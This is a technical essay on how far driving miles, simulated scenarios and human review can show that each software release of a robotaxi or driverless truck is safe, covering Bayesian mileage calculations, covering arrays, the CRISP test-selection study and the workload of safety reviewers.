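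Waymo pools its miles across software releases. It argues that dividing them by release would leave too few in each group for a reliable result, and that safety researchers often pool data in this way. Studies of automatic emergency braking combine systems from several manufacturers. Waymo uses the pooled miles to measure its cars' overall effect on crashes, but judges the safety of a new release through its readiness review and safety case.

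There is also an engineering argument for pooling. If a simple safety subsystem, such as an unchanged runtime monitor, prevents most of the serious crashes, the overall crash rate may barely change between releases. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a retrained driving model makes different mistakes and the subsystem may not catch the new ones equally well.

Companies could also abuse pooling. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues note that a company would have to redesign or update its car after a fatal failure, which could make the data on that death obsolete. A company could therefore keep counting its safe miles after every update while dismissing each serious crash as the result of a fault it has since fixed. A consistent policy would treat miles and crashes from before an update alike.

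A third option is to count old miles at a discount. The difficulty is to decide how large the discount should be.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it as test results come in. The prior can draw on simulations, design reviews and other evidence, but nobody has grounds for specifying it in full detail. Those details can determine the result if testing produces no failures, though they hardly matter after many.

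Conservative Bayesian inference avoids most of this guesswork. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support. Many different priors will fit those beliefs, and each gives a probability, given the miles driven, that the car is safe enough. The assessor reports the lowest of these probabilities.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple safety subsystem. The assessor also believes that no car can have a death rate below one per 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

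If nobody has died, the worst case consists of two possible cars. The 90% goes to a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, the least safe one that still meets the goal. The other 10% goes to a car very slightly worse than human drivers. Of all the cars that are not safe enough, this one is the most likely to have driven so far without a death. The odds in favour of the safe car therefore start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which corresponds to 95%. If p is the human death rate and ε is a rate 100 times lower, the distance required is:

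n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = about 69 million miles

This total of 69 million miles is a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires, and the reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence. If that confidence is 10% instead of 90%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 90% confidence, one death would raise the total to about 1.6 billion miles by the same method. The increase is so large because, in the worst case, a death would be almost impossible in a car that meets the goal, so it would be strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

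Zhao and colleagues then apply the method to an update. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. Engineers replace it with version B, and the assessor is 80% confident that B is no more dangerous than A. One might expect B to need fewer miles than A did, but it needs about 170 million more. (Solving the formula gives 177 million.)

The reason is in the worst case, which now has three possibilities.

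| Possibility | Probability before any driving | Probability after A's 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are 100 times safer than human drivers | 70% | 74% |
| Both versions are very slightly worse than human drivers | 10% | 5% |
| A is almost perfect, but B is very slightly worse than human drivers | 20% | 21% |

If version A has a clean road record before an update turns it into version B, that record makes it less likely that both versions are too dangerous. But it isn't evidence against the possibility that A was almost perfect and the update made it too dangerous, because an almost perfect A would have had the same record. Only miles driven by B can make that possibility less likely.

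A needed fewer miles because the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence in it. For B, the assessor has only a comparison with A. If the assessor had equally good direct grounds for confidence in B, B would also need 69 million miles, and the assessor could ignore A. Zhao and colleagues consider that option but say it may be unwise to discard knowledge, although comparing the results with and without it can be informative.

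A's record helps B a little. Without it, the same formula gives 194 million miles for B, so A's 69 million miles reduce B's requirement by about 17 million. A longer record would add little, because B's requirement never falls below about 160 million miles however far A drives. Beyond a certain point the requirement even rises slightly, because a very long clean record makes it more likely that A was almost perfect, which is the case where B can be worse than A.

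The result depends heavily on the assessor's confidence in the update.

| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Miles B must drive without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | About 43 weeks |

If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the formula adds the two versions' miles. Anyone who pools all miles to judge the current release is therefore assuming that certainty. With 99% confidence, B would need no road miles of its own if A had a somewhat longer record, about 93 million miles.

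But 99% is hard to justify. Under the zero-failure rule, a company that relied only on its update history would need about 300 updates in a row that did not make the cars more dangerous. At one update every three weeks, this would take 17 years, and the company would also need a way to know that each one had done no harm. In practice, most of the confidence has to come from the impact analysis, the tests and the people who review them.

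### Changed conditions and incomplete records

Two papers from August 2026 extend this method. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how far driving in one season counts as evidence of safety in another. In their example, winter turns to summer while the car, its software and the city stay the same. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Before testing, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, in either season. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

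With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises the figure to 89.9%. The winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 summer ones would, so one summer scenario counts for about eight winter ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high the final confidence can go.

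Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Their formula could stay much the same, but its inputs would be harder to find. Weather and traffic records show how often rain, darkness and heavy traffic occur in each season, so an assessor can use them to judge whether summer is safer. No such record exists for a newly retrained model. Even for the seasons, they cite the drop from 14% to 9% as a reason for their 90% confidence but do not calculate that confidence from it.

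*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when records lack detail. Its example is a runtime monitor, which can mistakenly step in when it isn't needed or fail to step in when it is. Some logs record that the monitor made a mistake but not which kind. The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about one mistake in nine billion decisions.

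The distinction between the monitor's two kinds of mistake makes no difference until the monitor makes one, but it can make a large difference after that. Suppose the first mistake comes after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind it was, and assumes that even a good monitor occasionally makes both kinds, needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the same confidence. An assessor who ignores the distinction would ask for about a thousandth as many. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds, no number of correct decisions is enough after a mistake of that kind, because the mistake could mean that the monitor was never good.

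Cautious calculations can therefore produce overconfident results when the records are too coarse. Better records take work, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to judge whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad give the infeasible amount of human judgement required as one reason companies may lack detailed records. Their numbers are illustrative, and they have not converted them into crash rates for whole vehicles.

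Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. But a car may spend a long time in easy conditions, where even a poor monitor can avoid mistakes. When the assessor allows for this, confidence rises at first with the number of correct decisions, then falls towards zero. The same concern applies to miles, since ten million miles on quiet streets are weaker evidence than ten million in varied traffic. Their results hold only between significant software updates, unless assessors combine them with a model of the change, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues.

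### Crash figures pooled over many releases

Most companies that run driverless cars publish few or no mileage figures, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta from September 2020 to June 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police-reported crashes in the same counties. It adjusts the human rates to reflect the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report.

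On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85% in a peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles, as reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Waymo put it at 92% when the total reached 170 million miles. The reduction in all injury crashes has stayed at 82% since the 170-million-mile point. The 95% figure rests on very few crashes, since Waymo's percentages imply about three in 271 million miles, against 58 at the human rate.

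Teoh and colleagues' independent study supports the general result, although its data end in 2024. They found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher, though on few miles. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains the low number of injuries. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate does not mean that Waymo's cars drive as well as a careful person.

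The gap is too large to be due to chance, and two methods with different weaknesses both show it. The pooled figures are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer than average human drivers on city streets. As Waymo itself argues, they are also indirect evidence about new releases, because the same company approved the earlier releases using broadly similar checks. But the average could be good even if an occasional release were bad.

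A bad release could go unnoticed in pooled crash data. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 12 million miles in three weeks before Waymo withdrew it. The pooled reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%. If the release had injury crashes at the average human rate, more than five times Waymo's average, the company could still report 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

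About half of the miles in the pool were driven after September 2025, when the total was 127 million according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The figures are therefore more relevant to current software than their starting date suggests. But Waymo has been adding cities and adapting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and older miles may be a poor guide to both.

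Outsiders can estimate the safety record of more recent software by subtracting one published total from the next. Waymo estimated that its cars had avoided 707 injury crashes by March 2026 and 841 by June, a difference of 134 over about 50 million miles. Allowing for rounding, that is 80% to 86% fewer injury crashes than at the human rate, similar to the reduction over the whole record. The published percentages also imply that there were no new serious-injury crashes in the quarter, compared with about ten at the human rate, though Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. These results are encouraging for the software in use that spring, but one quarter can include several releases.

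Dividing the data into smaller groups quickly leaves too few crashes in each to compare them. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. But there were 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, so chance could explain the whole difference. Two full years of driving cannot show whether the cars improved, and seven weeks on one release would show even less, at least until the fleet is much larger.

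Some faults would not appear in these figures even if there were separate figures for every release. The school-bus violations caused no collisions, so they do not count as crashes. The figures also exclude freeway driving, because Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a recall of 4,488 vehicles after eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026. None caused a collision, but Waymo suspended all freeway trips until it could be confident that its cars would handle closed lanes.

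## Why the number of test scenarios grows, and which tests to repeat

Road driving produces evidence too slowly to show that one release is safe before the next is due, so developers rely heavily on scenario tests, many of them in simulation. But there are far more possible scenarios than anyone can run, and the number grows whenever a company starts operating in a new city, adds a vehicle model or lets its cars drive in heavier rain.

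### Ten factors with five values each

Suppose engineers describe a robotaxi's encounter with a stopped school bus by ten factors. These are the car's speed, its distance from the bus when the red lights come on, the bus's lane, the number of lanes, the daylight, the weather, the position of the nearest child, the state of the stop arm, the traffic behind the car and the behaviour of the cars beside it. If each factor has five possible values, the number of different encounters is:

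5^10 = 9,765,625

An eleventh factor would bring the total to almost 49 million. The number grows quickly even when each factor has only two values. *ComOpT* (2021), which presents a tool for testing driving software, puts the worst case for N such factors at 2^N scenarios, which is more than a million for 20 factors.

Engineers need far fewer tests if most faults depend on only two or three conditions at once, such as a low sun and a bus in the oncoming lane. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each pair of factors has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Every test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these pairs. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every pair at least once, and engineers can build one for triples in the same way.

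| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Number of tests that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 45 |
| Every triple of values | 15,000 | 225 |
| Every combination of all ten factors | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

As factors are added, the number of tests in a covering array grows much more slowly than the number of possible cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists arrays that cover every combination of values for any four factors when each factor has six values. Ten factors take 3,713 tests and 20 factors take 6,015. Testing every possible case would take about 60 million tests for ten factors and about 3.7 quadrillion for 20.

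A set of tests built for pairs of factors can miss a fault that depends on three. Suppose the car moves off too soon only when the sun is low, the bus is in the oncoming lane and another vehicle is close behind. Any three factors have 125 combinations of values, and 45 tests can include at most 45 of them, so the set misses at least 64% of three-way combinations. The 225 tests in the larger set would catch this fault, but they miss at least 64% of four-way combinations.

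Covering arrays also leave gaps between the chosen values. If engineers test speeds of 25 and 35 mph, they may miss a fault that occurs only around 30. They may also miss faults that depend on the order of events, such as whether the stop arm comes out before or after the car has stopped. The combinations also leave out any factor that nobody has listed.

How much these gaps matter depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical fault. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of software failures. According to NIST, testing combinations of up to six is enough to find all errors in most software packages. It is less clear that this holds for a trained network, which responds to thousands of image details that no engineer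 has listed as factors. The 2019 paper still recommends covering arrays for testing neural networks that recognise objects, with random tests added to catch some of the larger combinations.

Researchers have used covering arrays to find real faults in driving software, though this doesn't show how many faults remain. Using *ComOpT*, they found situations in which Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, hit pedestrians on a crossing or could not make a simple right turn. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists other uses, including testing three-way combinations for lane changes and choosing which tests to repeat after a software change.

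### New roads, weather and vehicles

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the southern United States, has widened its operating domain with each release. According to Aurora (2026), its first driverless release, in April 2025, covered the route between Dallas and Houston. The second added night driving and the third added El Paso. The fourth, in February 2026, tripled the network to ten routes and added rain, fog and heavy wind. Such weather had restricted Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time the year before. In May, Aurora said the next release would cover more severe rain and the full range of complex construction scenarios on its highway routes.

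These extensions multiply the number of scenarios. Suppose a company has 1,000 scenarios for one route in dry daylight. Adding night driving brings the number to 2,000, adding rain brings it to 4,000, and covering ten such routes brings it to 40,000. Many of the new scenarios will closely resemble old ones, since a lane change at night is much the same on two Texas highways, but someone has to judge which are similar enough to skip.

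Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It had first driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests on board, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo also made many versions of each simulated scenario by varying the car's behaviour, the actions of others and the surroundings. The cars use the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), so engineers have to repeat tests for both kinds of road after changing either.

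Each type of vehicle also adds tests. Waymo has California's approval to run driverless service with the Ojai, a vehicle built by Zeekr, as well as with its Jaguar cars. Vehicles differ in weight, braking and sensor position, so a manoeuvre that is safe in one may be too abrupt or too late in another.

When owners of private cars decline updates, more software versions stay on the road. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five updates, two to a car's adaptive cruise control and three to its lane keeping. If each function can have its original software or any one of its updates, there are 3 × 4 = 12 possible configurations. If owners could also combine several updates to the same function, there would be 2^5 = 32. A maker can avoid most of this growth by including all earlier changes in every update, which would leave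 only six versions. Robotaxi companies control their own fleets, so they have a mixture of versions mainly during a rollout.

### Published test counts

Aurora ran more than four million tests before it cleared its February 2026 release. That was at least 16 tests for each of the 250,000 driverless miles its trucks had driven by then. Amazon's *AUMOVIO and AWS Join Forces to Transform Autonomous Driving Development*, a press release from two of Aurora's suppliers, says that Aurora's system had satisfied more than 10,000 requirements and passed 4.5 million tests in its validation for driverless operation, an average of about 450 tests per requirement.

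Waymo counts simulated miles instead of tests, and it reported billions of them in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). In August it reported tens of billions, but it is unclear whether that is a weekly figure or a total. A simulated mile may contain several difficult events or none, so these figures are not comparable with Aurora's.

It is also hard to judge coverage from the totals. Aurora's two figures are similar even though its operating domain grew, and the company has not published how many of the four million tests were new, how many distinct situations they represented or how many failed at first. Four million versions of a car cutting in could leave out a whole class of hazard. The school-bus example describes just one kind of event, and it has more than twice that many possible encounters.

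### Choosing tests after an update

Engineers who cannot rerun every test after an update can run a selection, or start with the tests most likely to expose a fault so that a faulty release fails early. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes several ways to do this. In one, engineers rank tests by the shape of the road, preferring a varied set that needs few resources to run. In another, they use speed, throttle and weather to estimate which tests are most likely to end in a collision.

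Bombarda and colleagues, three of whom work for General Motors, propose CRISP, a method that ranks tests by how close the car came to failing them before the update. They tried it on simulated models of seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, in 22 driving scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios reproduce stretches of real road.

The simulated cars had two driver-assistance functions. Adaptive cruise control had to keep the car at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping had to keep it within one metre of the centre of the lane. Testing both functions on seven vehicles in 22 scenarios would have taken 308 tests. The researchers dropped some lane-keeping tests on straight roads, which would have shown little, and kept 224. The original software passed all 224.

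In a cruise-control test, the margin is the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead during the run minus the required 20 metres. If the smallest gap was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres. After an update, CRISP runs the test with the smallest margin first. The engineers calculate the margins once, on the original software, and reuse them for later updates.

CRISP also uses the margins to skip tests. If the seven vehicles' margins in a scenario differ by less than a chosen threshold, it tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to the other six. On a replica of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by 0.94, so with a threshold of 5, CRISP would test only the pickup truck.

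The researchers then made five updates, all of which caused failures. The table shows the results at the highest threshold, where CRISP skips the most tests.

| Update | Tests that failed after the update | Failures that CRISP missed | Reported time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control limited to 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 7 | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Following distance cut from 20 to 10 metres, with weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 1 | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
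| Lane keeping limited to 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 6 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping receives a much weaker signal about curves ahead | 7 of 91 | 0 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |

Bombarda and colleagues summarise this as saving up to about 4 hours while finding 95.6% of failures "for some OTA updates", and saving an average of 3.3 hours while finding 78.8%. At this threshold, the 95.6% comes from only one update, which shortened the following distance.

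CRISP saves 27% to 30% of the time needed to rerun every test of the updated function. Rerunning them all takes about 15 hours for cruise control and 9.5 for lane keeping. The savings are not measured against the reported 59 hours needed to run all 224 tests.

The reported times are inconsistent. The tests for the two functions add up to about 24 hours, not 59. At the highest threshold, CRISP runs one vehicle per scenario, or 19 of the 133 cruise-control tests. Since the researchers say that all tests take about the same time, this should save around 86% of the time, which does not match the reported saving. The researchers do not explain either difference, so the hours are less reliable than the counts of failures.

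If the two functions' tests take 24 hours together, engineers would save more time by working out which function had changed and skipping the other's tests than by using CRISP. This would save 9.5 hours after a cruise-control update and 15 after a lane-keeping update. But skipping those tests is safe only if the change does not affect the other function, and Waymo's school-bus fault came from that kind of unexpected effect.

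The detection figures are generous because they count a failing test that CRISP skips as found if the vehicle tested in its place also fails. This makes sense if engineers only want to know whether to stop the release, because one failure is enough. CRISP did well by this standard, finding at least one failure after each of the five updates. Engineers who want to know which vehicles are unsafe still have to run the skipped tests.

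The updates, such as cutting a car's braking force to a tenth, were also unusually harmful, and between 8% and 36% of the relevant tests failed. An ordinary regression might affect only one vehicle in one scenario, and CRISP would miss that regression whenever it tested a different vehicle in that scenario.

CRISP did worst after the update that shortened the lane-keeping system's planning, when it missed 68% of the failures. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the vehicles behaved too differently for one vehicle to represent the rest. The method works best when vehicles behave alike and when the tests that were closest to failing before the update are still the riskiest after it. Engineers cannot be sure of either condition in advance, and they would have to run the skipped tests to find out how many failures they missed.

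The results for ordering the tests were mixed. With CRISP, failing tests came 26th on average, compared with 37th for AP-DISC, an existing method that detects sudden jumps in a car's signals, and 57th in random order. But AP-DISC found the first failure sooner, after 1.6 tests on average compared with 3.0 for CRISP. After the update that changed the following distance, which CRISP uses to calculate its margins, CRISP took nine tests to find a failure, while random order took about three.

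The two functions in the study rely on a conventional controller, which plans with an explicit model of the car's motion. Retraining a large driving model, by contrast, could change its behaviour in ways largely unrelated to the old margins. Some requirements also have no obvious margin. Staying stopped for a school bus, for example, is pass or fail, and a car that passed under the old release may have given no sign of how close it was to moving.

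Large developers can also buy more computing time instead of skipping tests, though they cannot add experienced safety engineers as easily. In the CRISP study, a test took about six and a half minutes, based on the times for the separate functions. At that rate, four million tests would take 50 years on one computer or a week on 2,600.

### What simulation leaves to people

A simulated test is good evidence only if the real car would have behaved in much the same way. To check this, engineers can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator, run the same software and compare the result with the recording, including when the car detects each object, when it brakes and where it stops. They have to decide how close the match must be, and for which conditions. A simulator that accurately models braking on a dry road may inaccurately model how spray from a truck affects lidar. Updating the simulator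 can also make earlier comparisons out of date.

The check is hardest for events that nobody has recorded. Waymo's World Model, introduced in February 2026, generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes its fleet has never encountered. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can type a request to change the weather or time of day, rearrange the road, or test what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of yielding. Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a driver going the wrong way.

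Waymo says these scenes are highly realistic, but its announcement includes no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on the road. For a scene with an elephant, there may be no real lidar data for comparison. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, which it considers the most realistic because they start from real footage, but the model has to generate the lidar data that these videos lack. Waymo says long scenes are harder to simulate because they take more computing and their quality is difficult to keep stable.

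People also have to define what counts as a pass. The cruise-control rule in the CRISP study is easy to compute, but its 20-metre gap is generous in a traffic jam and only 0.6 seconds of travel at 120 km/h. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarising a 2024 seminar in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, argue that testers should count failures and also weigh how severe each one is and how it affects the safety of the whole system. Goals can also conflict. A car that brakes for every shadow that could be a pedestrian may avoid hitting people but obstruct traffic.

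ISO 21448, the standard for insufficient performance, requires companies to set such limits in advance. As Nouri and colleagues explain, a company first chooses an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one harmful event in a given number of kilometres. It then sets a validation target, such as a number of hours of testing without hazardous behaviour. The standard doesn't specify these numbers. A company may instead aim to cause fewer crashes than human drivers, but then it has to decide how many fewer and which drivers to compare against.

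Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how the company divides this work. For each claim in the safety case, staff decide early what evidence would be enough. Teams then collect it, and safety specialists assess it and can ask for more. Company leaders review the evidence again before they approve a release. Aurora judges whether it has tested a lane change enough by looking at the manoeuvre itself and at the skills the manoeuvre depends on, such as keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

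Aurora also simulated real fatal collisions on Interstate 45 in Texas, replacing the driver who had started each one with its own system, and found that none would have occurred. This is useful evidence that the system avoids certain human errors, such as drifting out of a lane. But replaying human crashes does little to reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault.

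To find such cases, someone has to think of situations not yet on the list. Engineers can generate tests automatically from written specifications, but Troubitsyna and colleagues point out that these tests will have the same gaps as the specifications. They expect that some dangers will always remain unknown until a system encounters them in use. Aurora tries to reduce the number of unknown dangers by varying speed, lane position and distance in rare events, and by making these events more common in its tests than they are on the road.

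According to Amazon's press release, engineers used to spend weeks searching recorded drives by hand. With the suppliers' new software, they can search for every case in which a pedestrian entered the road at night in rain. This is faster, but someone still has to decide which situations to search for.

A situation that engineers have anticipated can still cause trouble in a different form. In February 2026, Waymo published scenes that included a suburban street under deep floodwater. Two months later, one of its cars encountered a real flood on a faster road. Waymo has not said which flood scenarios it had tested by then. Depth, current, lighting and the car's speed can all vary on a single flooded street, so simulating one version is only a small part of the work. Engineers also have to examine the failures in these tests, which takes more time as the number of tests grows.

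### Robots that people test by hand

General-purpose robots depend even more on human testers. A robot's policy is the trained model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements. Simulators don't reproduce soft objects, friction or the small contacts between a robot's fingers and objects well, so researchers usually compare policies on real robots. A person arranges the objects, starts the robot, watches for danger, scores the result and puts everything back for the next trial.

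In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues spread this work over seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. The testers chose their own tasks and surroundings. They ran two policies one after the other on the same task without knowing which was which, then scored both and said which they preferred. The researchers combined more than 600 of these paired comparisons into a ranking of seven policies. The variety of tasks makes the ranking more general, but the top policy could still be bad at a particular task.

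In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute tested fewer tasks under tighter control. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The researchers randomized the order of the policies and did not tell the testers which one was running, so that the testers' expectations could not affect the scores.

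Small differences between policies take many trials to detect. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 80% of attempts at a task and a new one in 90%. With 50 trials of each, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 200 trials of each policy. If each trial and its reset take five minutes, the 400 trials take a person about 33 hours, and repeating the comparison for 20 tasks takes about 670 hours.

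Both studies measured how well robots complete tasks, not how often they hurt someone or break something. Harmful events should be much rarer than failed tasks. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an accident to show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one accident per 1,000 attempts. At five minutes per trial, that is 250 hours to test one task for one release.

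## How much checking people can do

Anyone can work out in advance how many hours a set of robot trials will take. For a release of driving software this is harder. Some of the work is the same for every release, some depends on the size of the change, and some depends on what the tests turn up. A rough formula adds these up over a year:

yearly hours = releases × (fixed review + affected items × hours per item + scenarios × share flagged × hours per flag)

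Fixed review is the work that every release needs, however small, such as writing readiness reports and meeting to decide on them. The affected items are the requirements, hazard analyses and safety-case claims that engineers identify in the change impact analysis. A flag is a test result that a person has to look at.

### An illustrative year

Suppose a company puts out 26 releases a year. Each needs 2,000 hours of fixed review. Engineers re-examine 300 affected items at 2 hours each. The company also runs a million scenarios, its software flags 0.1% of the results, and each flag takes an engineer half an hour. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves:

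26 × (2,000 + 300 × 2 + 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5) = 26 × 3,100 = 80,600 hours

If an engineer can spend 1,600 hours a year on this work, the company needs about 50 engineers. The table shows how many it needs when one or more of the inputs change.

| Case | Hours a year | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80,600 | 50 |
| Twice as many affected items | 96,200 | 60 |
| Twice as many releases, each with half the affected items | 145,600 | 91 |
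| Twice as many releases, each with as many affected items as before | 161,200 | 101 |
| Ten times as many scenarios, same share flagged | 197,600 | 124 |
| Ten times as many scenarios, a tenth of the share flagged | 80,600 | 50 |

Splitting the same changes into smaller releases still requires 41 more engineers, because each release needs its own fixed review and scenario run. In the starting example, fixed review takes almost two-thirds of the hours and triage only 16%, so a perfect triage tool would save 8 of the 50 engineers. With ten times as many scenarios, triage takes two-thirds of the hours, and the same tool would save 81 of 124 engineers.

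The triage workload will grow unless the share of scenarios flagged falls as fast as the number of scenarios rises. A company can lower that share by improving the car, making the simulator more realistic or writing clearer rules for what counts as a failure. It can also loosen the threshold for a flag, but that may hide real faults.

The share can fall only so far. Suppose the car fails in one scenario out of 20,000. Ten million scenarios then contain 500 genuine failures, which fit within the 1,000 flags that the engineers have time to check. A hundred million scenarios contain 5,000, so a filter that passed only 1,000 flags would hide at least 4,000 of them. Engineers can group failures that seem to have the same cause and study one from each group. This saves a lot of time, but if the grouping is wrong, they can miss a separate fault that was grouped with a known one.

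The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates its staffing needs in much the same way. According to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, analysts multiply the average time each activity has taken in the past by the number of such activities they expect in each of the next ten years. Specialists then adjust the result for growing fields such as drones, where past hours are a poor guide. No developer of automated driving has published equivalent figures for its releases, so outsiders cannot put real numbers into the formula.

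### Why work waits before everyone is busy

Fifty engineers would be enough only if the work arrived at a perfectly even rate. But several difficult failures may arrive on one day and none on the next, and reviewers cannot save their idle hours for later.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes jobs in order of arrival. The jobs arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average. Let u be the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The chance that a new job finds exactly k others in the system is (1 − u)u^k, so on average it finds u/(1 − u). Each of those takes one average service time to finish, which gives:

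mean wait = u/(1 − u) service times

When an assessor is busy 50% of the time, a new job waits on average as long as one job takes to complete. The average wait is 4 times as long at 80%, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. If an assessor needs two working days to review each change to a safety case, an engineer who submits a change will wait an average of 8 working days for the review to start at 80%, and 38 at 95%. At Tesla's recent pace, two more releases would be due in those 38 days.

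Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. With ten assessors who can all do the same work, the mean wait when they are busy 95% of the time is about 1.7 service times, or a little over three days. But a lidar specialist cannot do a brake specialist's work, so a company with ten specialists may have ten separate queues. Jobs also tend to bunch together before a release date, which makes waits longer than in the model. If all jobs took the same time, the wait for a single assessor would be half as long.

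The company in the example would have to employ 63 engineers instead of 50 to keep them busy only 80% of the time. A manager may see the extra 13 as waste, since 50 could in theory do all the work. Without them, the company has to delay releases or let its reviewers hurry.

### Reading faster and finding less

The best measurements of hurried review come from ordinary software. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from a training course in which programmers log their time and every defect they find. After allowing for differences in the programmers' ability, it found that those who reviewed their code more slowly found a larger share of the defects. At 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half.

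At 200 lines an hour, one person needs 25 hours to review a change of 5,000 lines, and many of the defects may remain. However, the programmers were reviewing their own short exercises. Someone reviewing a large program written by another person might notice defects the writer would miss, or might understand the program less well.

*Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006) describes a study in which about 50 developers at Cisco carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. In 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. They also found fewer per line in changes longer than a few hundred lines, and did worse after an hour or so of reading. Cohen's company sells code review software. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some of the fast reviews may have found few because the code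 was simple and clean.

These speeds apply to the hand-written parts of an automated driving system, such as a runtime monitor. When a network is retrained, engineers review the training data and test results instead, and there are no comparable measurements of how fast a person can do that well.

### Long watches and rare faults

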